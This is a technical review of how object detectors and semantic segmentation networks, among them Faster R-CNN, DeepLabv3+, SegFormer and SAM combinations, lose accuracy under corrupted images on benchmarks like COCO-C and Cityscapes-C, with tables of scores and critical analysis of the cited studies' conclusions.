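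Training can evidently change the share of clean AP that a detector keeps under corruption considerably, even if the backbone explains most of the differences between detectors. Pathak and colleagues conclude that the training procedure contributes little, but in their GLEE results, a second training stage raises the clean AP of GLEE-Plus from 44.0 to 60.4 and its pixelated AP only from 36.2 to 41.9, so the share it keeps falls from 82% to 69%. The share for GLEE-Pro falls only from 88% to 85%.

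The researchers plotted the features of clean and heavily pixelated images at several depths of the backbone to see where the damage occurs inside a detector. The two sets of features form separate clusters in the early layers, overlap more in the later layers, and overlap strongly after the stage that combines information from several image scales with the text. These plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so they are only suggestive, but they fit the 2019 finding that robustness depends mainly on how well the backbone encodes the image.

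Better text does not make up for a low-quality image, because it can tell a detector what to look for but cannot restore lost detail. Pathak and colleagues rewrote image captions to mention the low resolution (for example, "low-resolution cityscape"), but GLIP did about as well as it had with the original captions. Training another detector, FIBER, on more detailed descriptions also made little difference.

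### Small objects and the Cityscapes result

Faster R-CNN has almost the same clean AP on COCO and Cityscapes (36.3 and 36.4), but it loses 18.1 points on COCO-C and 24.2 on Cityscapes-C. Michaelis and colleagues suggest that small objects cause the larger drop, but they did not test this.

Corruption should reduce detection accuracy more for small objects than for large ones. An error of a few pixels lowers the IoU of a small box far more than that of a large one, as with the shifted labels under elastic transform. A small object also has fewer pixels, so the same blur or noise leaves less evidence that it is there.

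*Robust Onion* reports that, under pixelation, detectors on COCO keep more of their score on objects of at least 96 by 96 pixels than on those of at most 32 by 32. Classes with larger objects also tend to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.52, while how often a class appears makes almost no difference. Parking meters, stop signs and toilets are among the easiest to find in pixelated images.

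On ODinW-13, a collection of 13 detection datasets, detectors keep around 60% of their clean score under strong pixelation, nearly twice the share they keep on COCO. This could be because only about 10% of the objects in ODinW-13 are small, compared with 42% in COCO. But half of the ODinW-13 images contain a single object, compared with 12% in COCO, and detectors are also more robust when an image contains few objects. This comparison cannot separate the two effects.

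Corruption reduces detectors' accuracy by about the same share on LVIS as on COCO. LVIS uses the same photographs as COCO but labels 1,203 categories of objects, and about 58% of its objects are small, so detectors should lose more on LVIS if object size were decisive. Pathak and colleagues take the similar losses as a sign that the images matter more than the labels. But LVIS also differs from COCO in its classes and in the number of labelled objects per image, and these differences may be cancelling out the effect of size.

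None of these tests uses Cityscapes-C, which differs from COCO-C in other ways too. Its detectors are trained on 2,975 fair-weather images, while those for COCO-C are trained on about 115,000 varied images. The narrow training set probably accounts for part of the fall, since adding stylised training images raised rPC on Cityscapes-C to 47.4% even though the objects in the test images were just as small.

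Small objects are therefore a likely part of the explanation, but nobody has shown that they are the main one. It would help to score small, medium and large objects separately on Cityscapes-C, and to train a detector on only 2,975 COCO images to see whether its rPC on COCO-C drops towards the Cityscapes figure. DetecBench records AP by object size on COCO and finds that the scores for different sizes correlate strongly across detectors, so a detector that is good at large objects is usually good at small ones. This correlation doesn't show which size loses more AP under corruption.

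### What goes wrong in a damaged image

AP combines missed objects, false detections, wrong classes and badly placed boxes into one number, although these errors have different consequences for a car. Missing a pedestrian can lead to a collision, while a false detection may only cause unnecessary braking.

The published examples suggest that missed objects are a common result of corruption. Michaelis and colleagues show Faster R-CNN missing objects that a person can still see clearly through artificial snow. In an example from DetecBench, zoom blur and 3D fog cause a version of Deformable DETR to miss most of the objects and misplace some of the boxes it does draw. The PGD attack instead causes the same detector to report objects that do not exist. These are individual pictures that the researchers chose as illustrations, so they show which errors occur but not how often.

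Crowded scenes produce another kind of error. In pixelated images with only a few objects, FIBER can find three or four of them even when they overlap heavily. When there are many, it tends to draw one large box around the whole group. If that box contains ten sheep of equal size standing side by side, its IoU with any one sheep is at most 0.1. This counts as one false detection and ten missed sheep, even though the detector has recognized sheep in the picture.

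Pathak and colleagues measured how crowding affects robustness on COCO. Robustness to pixelation is high for images with one or two objects, starts to drop above three and levels off at around ten. The amount of overlap between objects has little effect, possibly because heavily overlapping objects are already hard to detect in clean images, so corruption has less room to lower the score.

A detector that misses an object usually gives no sign of it, because a missed object has no box and so no confidence value. An empty list of detections looks the same whether the road is clear or the image is too blurred to show anything. Becker and colleagues tested how well a detector's confidence reveals that an image is damaged. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen damaged image gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen clean one; guessing gives 50%. For one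 RetinaNet model, the confidence of the top three detections gave an AUROC of 52.9% at severity level 1, barely better than guessing, and 77.7% at level 5.

The group then built a separate monitor that uses features from several layers of the detector's backbone. It learns to place images with the same kind of damage close together, and its warning score is the distance from a typical clean image. With YOLOv10, it reached an AUROC of 88.6% at level 1 and 97.1% at level 5. A plain classifier trained on the same features to tell clean images from damaged ones reached 85.4% and 90.2%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from using the features, regardless of the training method.

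Such a monitor can warn that an image is bad, but it cannot identify which objects the detector has missed. In a test with 24 other types of distortion at five levels each, the distortions that were easiest to recognise generally caused larger losses of AP, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The linear correlation was only 0.41, because many distortions are almost perfectly recognisable but differ widely in how much they harm detection. A car could use the warning to slow down or switch to another sensor, but it would also do so for some images on which the detector still works well.

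## How far segmentation models fall

The baseline for semantic segmentation is still the study by Kamann and Rother, who tested 12 networks on corrupted Cityscapes images. Six are versions of DeepLabv3+ with different backbones: the lightweight MobileNet-V2, two ResNets and three sizes of Xception, a convolutional network that filters each feature channel separately. The other six come from other groups.

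Later papers use 16 of the study's 19 corruptions as Cityscapes-C (segmentation), four each from the blur, noise, digital and weather families. For DeepLabv3+ with Xception-71, the mIoU scores add up to 237.4 for blur, 86.3 for noise, 214.0 for digital damage and 153.5 for weather, so the average is

$$\frac{237.4 + 86.3 + 214.0 + 153.5}{16} = \frac{691.2}{16} = 43.2$$

The same network scores 78.6 on clean images, so it keeps 55% of that score. The noise scores cover only the first three severity levels. The table gives the same calculation for all 12 networks.

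| Network | Clean mIoU | Mean over 16 corruptions | Share kept | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 31.8 | 44% | 40.2 |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 36.8 | 48% | 39.8 |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 39.4 | 51% | 37.7 |
| DeepLabv3+, Xception-41 | 77.8 | 42.2 | 54% | 35.6 |
| DeepLabv3+, Xception-65 | 78.4 | 42.7 | 54% | 35.7 |
| DeepLabv3+, Xception-71 | 78.6 | 43.2 | 55% | 35.4 |
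| ICNet | 65.9 | 28.0 | 43% | 37.9 |
| FCN8s-VGG16 | 66.7 | 27.5 | 41% | 39.2 |
| DilatedNet | 68.6 | 30.2 | 44% | 38.4 |
| ResNet-38 | 77.5 | 36.4 | 47% | 41.1 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 34.6 | 44% | 44.2 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 40.0 | 49% | 40.9 |

A detector can miss an object, but a segmentation model has to give every pixel a class, so it labels a pedestrian it fails to recognise as something else. Kamann and Rother found that blur makes networks overlook distant people or confuse them with riders. In one blurred street scene, the Xception-71 version labels riders as pedestrians and large areas of road as sidewalk.

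### Does a more accurate network lose less?

Among the six versions of DeepLabv3+, the loss mostly shrinks as clean accuracy rises, from 40.2 points with MobileNet-V2 to 35.4 with Xception-71. Kamann and Rother conclude that robustness increases with clean performance in most cases. They contrast this with classification, where Hendrycks and Dietterich found that newer, more accurate networks lost about as much accuracy as older ones.

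Kamann and Rother name two exceptions within DeepLabv3+ to the claim that more accurate networks are more robust: Xception-65 on PASCAL VOC and the ResNets on ADE20K. The six networks outside DeepLabv3+ are stronger evidence against it. The three less accurate ones lose 38 to 39 points, and the three more accurate ones lose 41 to 44. PSPNet has a higher clean score than any version of DeepLabv3+ but does worse than the ResNet-50 version on corrupted images. GSCNN, the most accurate network in the study, does worse on corrupted images than all three Xception versions. Kamann and Rother also report that, outside DeepLabv3+, the loss relative to a reference model (rCD) rises slightly with clean accuracy, much as in classification.

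The two halves of the table are not quite comparable, because Kamann and Rother trained the DeepLabv3+ versions themselves but mostly used published copies of the other models. Even within DeepLabv3+, backbone type explains the pattern about as well as accuracy does. The three Xceptions differ in size but all lose between 35.4 and 35.7 points, and both ResNets lose more. Kamann and Rother speculate that Xception relies more on object shape and less on texture, but they did not test this.

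### What the parts of DeepLabv3+ contribute

To find out which design choices matter, Kamann and Rother changed one component of DeepLabv3+ at a time and retrained the network on clean images. This took 102 training runs across the three datasets.

DeepLabv3+ computes features with a backbone, processes them at several scales with a module called atrous spatial pyramid pooling (ASPP), and turns the result into class labels with a decoder. An ordinary convolution combines each position in the features with its immediate neighbours. An atrous (or dilated) convolution leaves gaps between the positions it samples, so it covers a larger area with the same number of weights. For example, a filter that samples three positions in a row spans 3 positions without gaps, but 13 if it samples every sixth one. DeepLabv3+ uses atrous convolutions in both its backbone and ASPP. ASPP runs three of them side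 by side, one sampling every 6th position, one every 12th and one every 18th, to capture both narrow and wide context around each position.

The Dense Prediction Cell is an alternative to ASPP that an automated search selected from many designs for its score on clean images. The long-range link carries early features, which still contain fine detail, past the later layers to the decoder. Global average pooling averages each feature channel over the whole image to add a summary of the scene. The reference model has atrous convolutions, ASPP and the long-range link, but no global average pooling.

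The table shows the results on Cityscapes with Xception-71.

| Change to the reference model | Clean | 4 noise corruptions | 12 other corruptions | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 21.6 | 50.4 | 43.2 |
| No atrous convolutions in the backbone | 77.9 | 14.4 | 49.3 | 40.5 |
| No ASPP | 73.9 | 23.8 | 48.3 | 42.1 |
| Dense Prediction Cell instead of ASPP | 78.8 | 13.5 | 48.5 | 39.8 |
| No long-range link | 77.9 | 20.7 | 49.6 | 42.4 |
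| Global average pooling added | 78.6 | 17.2 | 50.9 | 42.5 |

The Dense Prediction Cell has the best clean score and the worst corrupted one, so choosing it for its clean score would gain 0.2 points on clean images and lose 3.4 on corrupted ones. Its average over the 16 corruptions is 1.6 to 4.0 points lower than that of ASPP with five of the six backbones, and practically the same with ResNet-50. Its clean advantage does not hold for most backbones, since ASPP has the better clean score with four of the six. Kamann and Rother suspect that the search fitted the design too closely to clean images. They also suggest that the cell may learn less about wide surroundings than ASPP does, because it first passes everything through a single atrous convolution with fairly small gaps. Both ideas are plausible, but one searched design is weak evidence about automated search in general.

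Removing the atrous convolutions from the backbone lowers the score on corrupted images by 2.6 to 3.0 points with Xception-71 and the two ResNets, and by less than one point with the other three backbones. Kamann and Rother say atrous convolutions help under blur because neighbouring pixels in a blurred image are nearly identical, so a filter that skips some of them collects more information. However, most of the loss with Xception-71 comes from noise, which this explanation does not cover.

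ASPP shows the opposite pattern to the Dense Prediction Cell. Without ASPP, the Xception-71 version loses 4.7 points on clean images but only 1.1 on corrupted ones, and it does slightly better in noise. It therefore keeps 57% of its clean score under corruption, up from 55%, even though it is the worse network on both clean and corrupted images. Comparing detectors by rPC can mislead in the same way.

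The long-range link's effect depends on the backbone. Removing it lowers the corrupted average of ResNet-101 by 1.9 points but raises that of Xception-41 from 42.2 to 43.0, nearly as high as the much larger Xception-71. Noise is strongest in the early features, so the link may be passing it straight to the decoder, but that would not explain why ResNet-101 does better with the link. Global average pooling also has mixed effects, raising the average of MobileNet-V2 by 1.2 points and lowering that of ResNet-101 by about 2.0. Each result comes from one trained network, and differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

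### The same networks on other datasets

On PASCAL VOC, the Xception-71 version scores 76.7 on clean images and averages 58.9 over the same 16 corruptions. It keeps 77% of its clean score, compared with 55% on Cityscapes.

Noise accounts for most of the difference between PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes. Scores under the four noise corruptions average 58.8 on PASCAL VOC and 21.6 on Cityscapes. One reason may be that the same preset is effectively stronger on Cityscapes. At level 1, Gaussian noise leaves an average signal-to-noise ratio of 13.2 on Cityscapes and 18.6 on PASCAL VOC. Under blur, scores are lower on PASCAL VOC, averaging 53.8 compared with 59.4 on Cityscapes. This is consistent with the blur having a fixed width in pixels, which is larger relative to the smaller PASCAL VOC photographs.

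Some of the findings about components also change on PASCAL VOC. Atrous convolutions no longer help against blur. Kamann and Rother attribute this to PASCAL VOC images rarely containing the small, distant objects that networks without atrous convolutions tend to miss on Cityscapes. Global average pooling, which had mixed effects on Cityscapes, raises the clean score of every backbone by up to 2.2 points and generally improves robustness as well. An average over the whole image is probably more informative when the image shows one or two objects instead of a crowded street. The Dense Prediction Cell still reduces robustness, lowering Xception-71's average score on corrupted images by 2.5 points.

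On ADE20K, most of the effects nearly disappear, and only removing ASPP makes a large difference. The Dense Prediction Cell again gives the best clean score, 42.5, and slightly lower robustness. Clean scores start at 33.1, and Kamann and Rother suggest that design choices only show their full effect in networks that already perform well. Their advice on individual components therefore applies mainly to street scenes.

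### SegFormer and the jump in scores

Two years later, *SegFormer* reported far better results on Cityscapes-C (segmentation). Its largest version, B5, averages 65.8 mIoU over the 16 corruptions, which is 80% of its clean score of 82.4. According to its appendix, the paper tested noise at three severity levels and the other 12 corruptions at all five, as Kamann and Rother did.

SegFormer-B5 beats DeepLabv3+ with Xception-71 by 3.8 points on clean images and by 22.6 on corrupted ones. The four noise corruptions, on which SegFormer-B5 averages 61.6 and DeepLabv3+ averages 21.6, account for 44% of the gap on corrupted images.

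SegFormer divides the image into overlapping patches spaced four pixels apart. Four transformer stages then compute features at resolutions from 1/4 to 1/32 of the original, and a small decoder combines them. In the deepest stage, attention lets each position use information from across the image, while the features of DeepLabv3+ depend on a smaller area. SegFormer also uses small convolutions instead of the position codes that most transformers add to patches, which makes it less sensitive to changes in image size.

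The paper does not establish which of these features, if any, produces the robustness. It also takes its comparison scores from Kamann and Rother, who trained their networks differently. They used 513 by 513 pixel crops because their hardware could not handle the recommended 769, and their scores on clean images were below the published ones. SegFormer was trained on 1,024 by 1,024 crops.

Models with similar clean accuracy can differ widely under corruption. Rodriguez Salgado, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured all six sizes of SegFormer in *Global Average Feature Augmentation for Robust Semantic Segmentation with Transformers*. The smallest, B0, scores 76.3 on clean images and averages 49.2 on the 16 corruptions. DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-50 scores 76.6 on clean images but averages 36.8 on the corruptions, even though its backbone has about seven times as many parameters.

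Another test suggests that Kamann and Rother's DeepLabv3+ scores are unusually low. In *Segment-Anything Models Achieve Zero-shot Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a different copy of DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101, at severity levels 1 to 3 only. Its clean score of 77.3 is almost the same as the 77.1 in Kamann and Rother. On altered colour saturation, it averages 75.5 over those three levels, while Kamann and Rother's copy averages 41.5 over all five. Even if Yan and Wang's copy scored zero at levels 4 and 5, its five-level average would be 45.3, which is still higher. Therefore, either the two copies were trained differently or the two groups used different corruption code.

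This affects how large SegFormer's lead appears. SegFormer-B0 is 9.8 points ahead of Kamann and Rother's ResNet-101 version over the 16 corruptions, but only 3.9 points ahead (53.8 to 49.9) over the same corruptions in the tests by Yan and colleagues. The absence of levels 4 and 5 probably explains part of the difference. SegFormer is more robust in both comparisons, but the 22.6-point gap in the original paper probably overstates how much of its advantage comes from its design.

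### Larger models and feature augmentation

Making a SegFormer model larger helps much more on corrupted images than on clean ones. From B0 to B5, the clean score rises by 6.1 points and the corrupted average by 17.5. Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues then improved every version further by changing how it was trained.

| Version | Encoder parameters (millions) | Clean | Corrupted | Clean, with augmentation | Corrupted, with augmentation |
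|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 3.4 | 76.3 | 49.2 | 76.4 | 57.4 |
| B1 | 13.1 | 78.5 | 52.8 | 78.2 | 61.7 |
| B2 | 24.2 | 81.0 | 58.3 | 81.2 | 66.7 |
| B3 | 44.0 | 80.9 | 60.7 | 81.5 | 68.2 |
| B4 | 60.8 | 82.6 | 65.4 | 82.1 | 69.0 |
| B5 | 81.4 | 82.4 | 66.7 | 82.2 | 69.3 |

Their method alters the features inside the network instead of the image. It averages each feature channel over all positions, which gives one number $x_c$ per channel, and adds a scaled copy of these numbers back at every position:

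$$\hat{X}_{c,j,m} = X_{c,j,m} + \epsilon\,\frac{x_c}{\lVert x \rVert_2}$$

Here $X_{c,j,m}$ is the feature in channel $c$ at row $j$ and column $m$, and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the change. The change applies with 30% probability during training and never during testing. It is based on the idea that damage such as noise affects a channel in much the same way everywhere in the image.

An experiment with a briefly fine-tuned B0 supports this idea. The full method raised the corrupted average from 50.5 to 56.2. Scaling up each feature separately, without the averaging step, eliminated nearly all of the gain, with a score of 50.6. Adding random noise to whole channels gave 51.8.

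The method adds 2% to the training time. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image, adds 47% and brings B5 to 69.0, almost the same score as with the faster method. The faster method has a clearer advantage on small networks such as B0, which scores 57.4 with it and 52.2 with AugMix.

Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues also tested the method on corruptions unlike the standard ones. On a second set of Cityscapes images with these corruptions, B5 improved from 58.8 to 63.9, a larger gain than on the standard set. The gains are therefore unlikely to come merely from the method's similarity to the standard corruptions. On corrupted ADE20K images, B5 improved from 38.4 to 40.5 but lost 1.1 points on clean ones.

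A further experiment deliberately broke the benchmark's central rule by training B0 on one test corruption at a time. Training on snow raised the average over the other 15 corruptions from about 51.0 to 57.3. After training on fog, the average over the 15 corruptions other than fog stayed at about 48. Training on one test corruption can therefore add several points on the rest, but this depends on which corruption is used.

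*Understanding the Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a new architecture, the Fully Attentional Network (FAN), which applies attention to feature channels as well as to positions in the image. In Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues' comparison, the large version averages 68.7 on the 16 corruptions and scores 82.3 on clean images. A later training method, STL, raises the corruption average to 69.2.

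The differences at the top are too small to rank these methods. Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues list the unmodified SegFormer-B5 twice with the same clean score of 82.4, but with corrupted-image scores of 65.8 (from the original paper) and 66.7. Since two measurements of the same design can differ by 0.9 points, a lead of 69.3 over 69.2 doesn't show that one method is better. All of these networks lose about 13 points on corrupted images, roughly a third of what DeepLabv3+ lost in 2019.

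### Segment Anything on street scenes

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a foundation model, meaning that its developers trained it on a large general dataset, in this case 11 million images with over a billion masks, so that others could use it for many tasks. SAM can outline almost any object but does not name it, so it cannot do semantic segmentation alone.

Yan and colleagues therefore combined SAM with a second network, either SegFormer or OneFormer, a transformer that handles several kinds of segmentation. The second network assigns a class to each pixel, and each region SAM outlines gets the most common class among its pixels. They tested the combination on Cityscapes with the 15 standard corruptions and the four validation corruptions. The averages below cover levels 1 to 3.

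| Model | Clean | Mean over 19 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| SAM with SegFormer | 73.0 | 59.5 |
| SAM with OneFormer | 80.0 | 69.0 |
| MobileSAM with OneFormer | 75.3 | 62.5 |
| SegFormer-B3 alone | 81.9 | 66.2 |
| OneFormer alone, Swin backbone | 83.0 | 73.5 |
| OneFormer alone, ConvNeXt backbone | 83.0 | 73.2 |

Yan and colleagues call the result zero-shot robustness because SAM itself had no training on Cityscapes, and they stress that the combination beats most of the convolutional networks they tested. But OneFormer with a Swin backbone does better without SAM, on clean images and on each of the 19 corruptions. Replacing SegFormer with OneFormer as the network that supplies the classes also adds 9.5 points. Much of the combination's robustness may therefore come from that network, and these results do not show that SAM's outlines make segmentation more robust.

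The scores are higher than the best SegFormer's 69.3, but they come from an easier test, which leaves out the two strongest severity levels for every corruption rather than only for noise. At level 5, SAM with OneFormer averages 49.8. SAM takes 452 milliseconds per image on the researchers' graphics card. MobileSAM, a version with less than a hundredth of the parameters, takes 8 milliseconds but scores 6.5 points lower on corrupted images.

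### The 76 models of SemSegBench

SemSegBench, the segmentation half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, compares many more designs under one protocol. Its 76 trained models range from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023), a family of large models. It scores robustness with GAM, which here is the worst result across the 15 standard corruptions at level 3.

The study reports "some correlation" between clean accuracy and this score in its main text, but a strong correlation in its summary table. The correlation has clear exceptions. DeepLabV3, the predecessor of DeepLabv3+, has poor robustness for its clean accuracy. InternImage does better than the other models, but even its score drops considerably from clean to corrupted images.

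As with detectors, the robustness of segmentation models has improved more slowly than their clean accuracy. Parameter count correlates moderately with clean accuracy and more weakly with robustness, so adding parameters is not a reliable way to make a model more robust. Architecture matters more than size across different designs, while size has a stronger effect within the SegFormer family, where the design stays the same from one version to the next.

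SemSegBench also finds that models with transformer backbones withstand corruption much better than those with convolutional ones. But it counts InternImage, the most robust family in the study, as a transformer. InternImage is built from deformable convolutions, which also made Faster R-CNN more robust, so its results are evidence that convolutional networks can withstand corruption well too.

Other results support this. Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues list ConvNeXt-T, a small modern convolutional network, at 54.4 on Cityscapes-C (segmentation) and 79.0 on clean images. Swin-T, a transformer of about the same size, scores 47.3 and 78.1. In tests by Yan and colleagues, OneFormer does almost equally well with either type of backbone. Older convolutional networks are clearly less robust than transformers, but newer designs and better training may explain this just as well as attention.

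Adversarial attacks are much more damaging than corruptions. Attacks that change each colour value by at most 8, the same limit as in DetecBench, reduce the accuracy of almost all 76 models to near zero. Under attacks that instead limit the total size of the change, more accurate models are more robust. Robustness to these attacks correlates positively but not strongly with robustness to corruption, so a method that improves one may not improve the other.

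The researchers conclude that Mask2Former, a transformer-based design, is merely harder to attack than the other models, not more robust. It seemed slightly more resistant at first, but when they limited the attack to changes of at most 2 per colour value instead of 8 and ran it for 40 steps instead of 20, Mask2Former's mIoU fell to 0.35, below the 3.8 of a small SegFormer.

Models that do well on clean Cityscapes images also do well on clean ADE20K images, with no outliers, but their worst-corruption scores on the two datasets have only a weak positive correlation. A street-scene benchmark is therefore a poor basis for choosing a robust model for indoor scenes.

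## Which corruptions hurt most, and why

Noise severely degrades both detection and segmentation, while fog and extra brightness usually do little damage. The effect of blur varies most, from the mildest of any corruption family for one segmentation network on Cityscapes to the worst for a detector on COCO-C.

The table compares the two tasks on the 12 corruptions they share, grouped by ImageNet-C family. The segmentation scores come from Kamann and Rother for DeepLabv3+ with the Xception-71 backbone and from *SegFormer* for SegFormer-B5. Both papers average the noise scores over only the first three severity levels. The detection scores, all without test-time adaptation, come from Gao and colleagues for Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 and from Belal and colleagues for the small YOLO-World.

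| Family (shared corruptions) | Xception-71, Cityscapes (mIoU) | SegFormer-B5, Cityscapes (mIoU) | Faster R-CNN, COCO-C (AP) | Faster R-CNN, Pascal-C (AP50) | YOLO-World, Pascal-C (AP50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse) | 15.0 | 57.8 | 9.1 | 13.8 | 16.8 |
| Blur (defocus, glass, motion) | 59.0 | 67.3 | 8.9 | 16.0 | 23.5 |
| Weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) | 42.8 | 62.5 | 30.3 | 53.4 | 60.3 |
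| Digital (contrast, JPEG) | 49.5 | 68.3 | 18.1 | 29.8 | 33.7 |

The columns use different metrics, images and severity levels, so only the order within a column is informative. The detection papers do not state a severity level for these scores, but it was probably high. Gao and colleagues' Faster R-CNN scores 38.9 AP in fog, more than the 2019 version scored on clean COCO images, but its average of 15.9 over all 15 corruptions is below the 2019 version's mPC of 18.2, which suggests harsher corruption.

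### Scores for single corruptions

Family averages hide large differences between individual corruptions, so the next table lists the 15 standard corruptions separately. A dash means the segmentation studies did not test that corruption.

| Corruption | Xception-71, Cityscapes | SegFormer-B5, Cityscapes | Faster R-CNN, COCO-C | Grounding DINO, COCO-C | YOLO-World, Pascal-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
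| Gaussian noise | 14.9 | 57.8 | 8.2 | 13.7 | 16.9 |
| Shot noise | 19.4 | 52.3 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| Impulse noise | 10.8 | 63.4 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
| Defocus blur | 60.9 | 68.6 | 12.9 | 16.8 | 32.4 |
| Glass blur | 52.0 | 64.1 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 11.3 |
| Motion blur | 64.1 | 69.1 | 9.1 | 13.6 | 26.9 |
| Zoom blur | – | – | 4.9 | 6.7 | 30.1 |
| Snow | 18.8 | 40.7 | 19.8 | 27.5 | 46.4 |
| Frost | 20.2 | 49.9 | 24.0 | 32.5 | 50.6 |
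| Fog | 64.1 | 78.5 | 38.9 | 44.2 | 70.4 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 81.0 | 38.4 | 44.1 | 73.6 |
| Contrast | 58.7 | 77.7 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 41.3 |
| Elastic transform | – | – | 16.5 | 22.5 | 42.0 |
| Pixelate | – | – | 6.2 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| JPEG | 40.2 | 58.8 | 13.2 | 21.1 | 26.1 |

Glass blur, zoom blur and pixelation are the three worst corruptions for all four unadapted detectors that Gao and colleagues tested on COCO-C. Kamann and Rother left out zoom blur and pixelation, so their study doesn't show whether these would be equally bad for segmentation. Among the corruptions they tested, the worst is a kind of noise for seven of their 12 networks and snow for the other five. These results understate the effect of noise, because the noise scores leave out the two strongest levels.

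The order of the 12 shared corruptions, from most to least harmful, is only roughly similar across the two tasks. The rank correlation between Xception-71 and Faster R-CNN on COCO-C is 0.45, where 1 would mean the same order. It rises to 0.85 without the three blurs, so blur causes most of the disagreement.

Image size probably explains why blur does less damage on Cityscapes, since the blur presets are much milder on a large Cityscapes frame than on a COCO photograph. On the smaller PASCAL VOC images, blur harms Xception-71 more than noise does, even though the task is still segmentation. Blur's rank therefore varies between datasets, and its mild effect on Cityscapes doesn't show that segmentation networks tolerate blur better than detectors do.

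Relative to other corruptions, snow and frost also hurt segmentation more than detection. Xception-71 scores 18.8 in snow, far below its average of 43.2 over the 16 corruptions, while Faster R-CNN on COCO-C scores 19.8, somewhat above its average of 15.9. One possible reason is that artificial snow and frost cover roads, walls and sky, which a segmentation network has to label and a detector can ignore. Another is the training data, since COCO includes photographs of skiers and Cityscapes excludes snowy conditions by design. Testing a segmentation network trained on COCO would help separate these explanations.

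Even within one task, the ranking of zoom blur can change greatly with the images and metric. For Faster R-CNN, it is the second-worst corruption on COCO-C, with an AP of 4.9, but the mildest of the four blurs on Pascal-C, with an AP50 of 25.7. PASCAL VOC has larger objects, and AP50 penalizes the box displacement caused by zoom blur less than AP does.

### Weather is not one effect

Xception-71 scores 68.0 under extra brightness and 64.1 in fog, but only 20.2 in frost and 18.8 in snow. This 49-point spread within the weather family is larger than the 44-point gap between the best and worst family averages. A network with an average weather score of 43 might therefore work well in fog and fail in snow, or be mediocre in both.

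The grouping of corruptions into families also varies between papers. The 2019 detection benchmark counts brightness as weather. Belal and colleagues list Grounding DINO's family averages on COCO-C as 34.7 for weather and 23.0 for digital corruptions, which match the individual scores only if brightness counts as digital. Moving brightness to weather changes the averages to 37.1 and 17.7, widening the gap between the two families from 12 to 19 points.

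Becker and colleagues propose grouping corruptions by where in the imaging process the fault arises and how it looks. They move brightness into an exposure group and split the digital family into separate groups for contrast, JPEG compression, pixelation and elastic transform. This makes the causes clearer, but it keeps fog, snow and frost together even though they affect a model very differently. Groups based on causes are useful for finding the faulty part of a camera, but the scores for individual corruptions are better for predicting how much a model's performance will drop.

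Even fog hurts some networks badly. PSPNet's score falls from 78.8 on clean images to 34.4 in fog, and ICNet and DilatedNet also lose about half their scores or more.

### The texture explanation

Kamann and Rother suggest that the worst corruptions are those that destroy texture, the fine local patterns of a surface. They put noise, snow, frost and JPEG compression in this group. They argue that blur, brightness, contrast and geometric distortion do less harm because they preserve texture to some extent. The idea builds on the earlier finding that image classifiers rely heavily on texture.

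A small example shows why fog and noise can have such different effects. Suppose an edge separates pixels with a value of 0.4 from pixels with a value of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fog at level 1 keeps 40% of the contrast in a typical image, so the difference across the edge shrinks from 0.2 to 0.08. The edge stays in the same place, and the fog adds few sharp edges nearby because its pattern changes gradually. A network that responds to relative differences can still find the edge.

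Gaussian noise at level 3 has a standard deviation of 0.18. The noise in two neighbouring pixels is independent, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.18 × √2, or about 0.25, which is more than the original step of 0.2. Even a smooth wall contains false edges as strong as the real edge, and the two are hard to distinguish in a network's early layers, which process small groups of pixels.

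Snow and frost lighten the image or reduce its contrast, as fog does, and they also add flakes and ice crystals with their own edges.

### JPEG and geometric distortion

JPEG compression fits the explanation fairly well, since it damages fine detail but mostly preserves colours and large shapes. Xception-71 drops to 40.2, well below its score in fog. Some networks with similar or better clean scores do far worse, including PSPNet at 21.4, ResNet-38 at 14.7 and GSCNN at 12.0. The evidence for detection is mixed. YOLO-World scores lower under JPEG compression than under reduced contrast on Pascal-C (26.1 against 41.3), but Faster R-CNN scores higher under JPEG compression (35.8 against 23.8).

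Loss of texture explains the results for geometric distortion less well. Bending the image should leave most textures recognisable, and the six versions of DeepLabv3+ score between 65.5 and 73.0. But the six other networks score only between 35.7 and 43.4, including GSCNN, which is the most accurate on clean images. Loss of texture cannot explain this gap. The split between the groups is so clear that it may come from a difference in how Kamann and Rother ran the two sets of models.

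Altered colour saturation is another exception, because it changes colours but leaves most edges in place. It still reduces Xception-71 to 47.1, compared with 70.7 for GSCNN, so some networks evidently depend on colour as well as texture.

### Blur: missing detail or misleading detail

Blur is the hardest case for the texture explanation because it removes fine patterns. If networks needed those patterns, strong blur should be about as harmful as noise. On Cityscapes it is much less harmful, which Kamann and Rother attribute to the texture that remains. On COCO-C it is as harmful as noise, which could be explained in the same way if too little texture remains. Both may be true, but because the texture explanation fits either result, it is hard to test without measuring the lost texture separately.

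Corruptions that add misleading detail as well as removing real detail may do more harm than those that only remove it. Defocus blur only softens edges, while glass blur also makes them ragged. Glass blur is worse than defocus blur for 10 of Kamann and Rother's 12 networks, for SegFormer-B5, and for every unadapted detector in the two detection papers. The difference is large for YOLO-World on Pascal-C, with an AP50 of 11.3 under glass blur and 32.4 under defocus blur.

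Results from test-time adaptation support the same conclusion. Adaptation changes the detector but cannot restore detail missing from the image, so a large gain means the image contained useful information that the original detector failed to use. Gao and colleagues' method raises Grounding DINO's AP on COCO-C from 5.3 to 23.6 under pixelation, from 21.1 to 29.2 under JPEG compression and from 7.5 to 14.5 under glass blur. It gains only 1.0 point under defocus blur and 1.2 under zoom blur. The low score under pixelation is therefore largely due to the unfamiliar look of the blocks.

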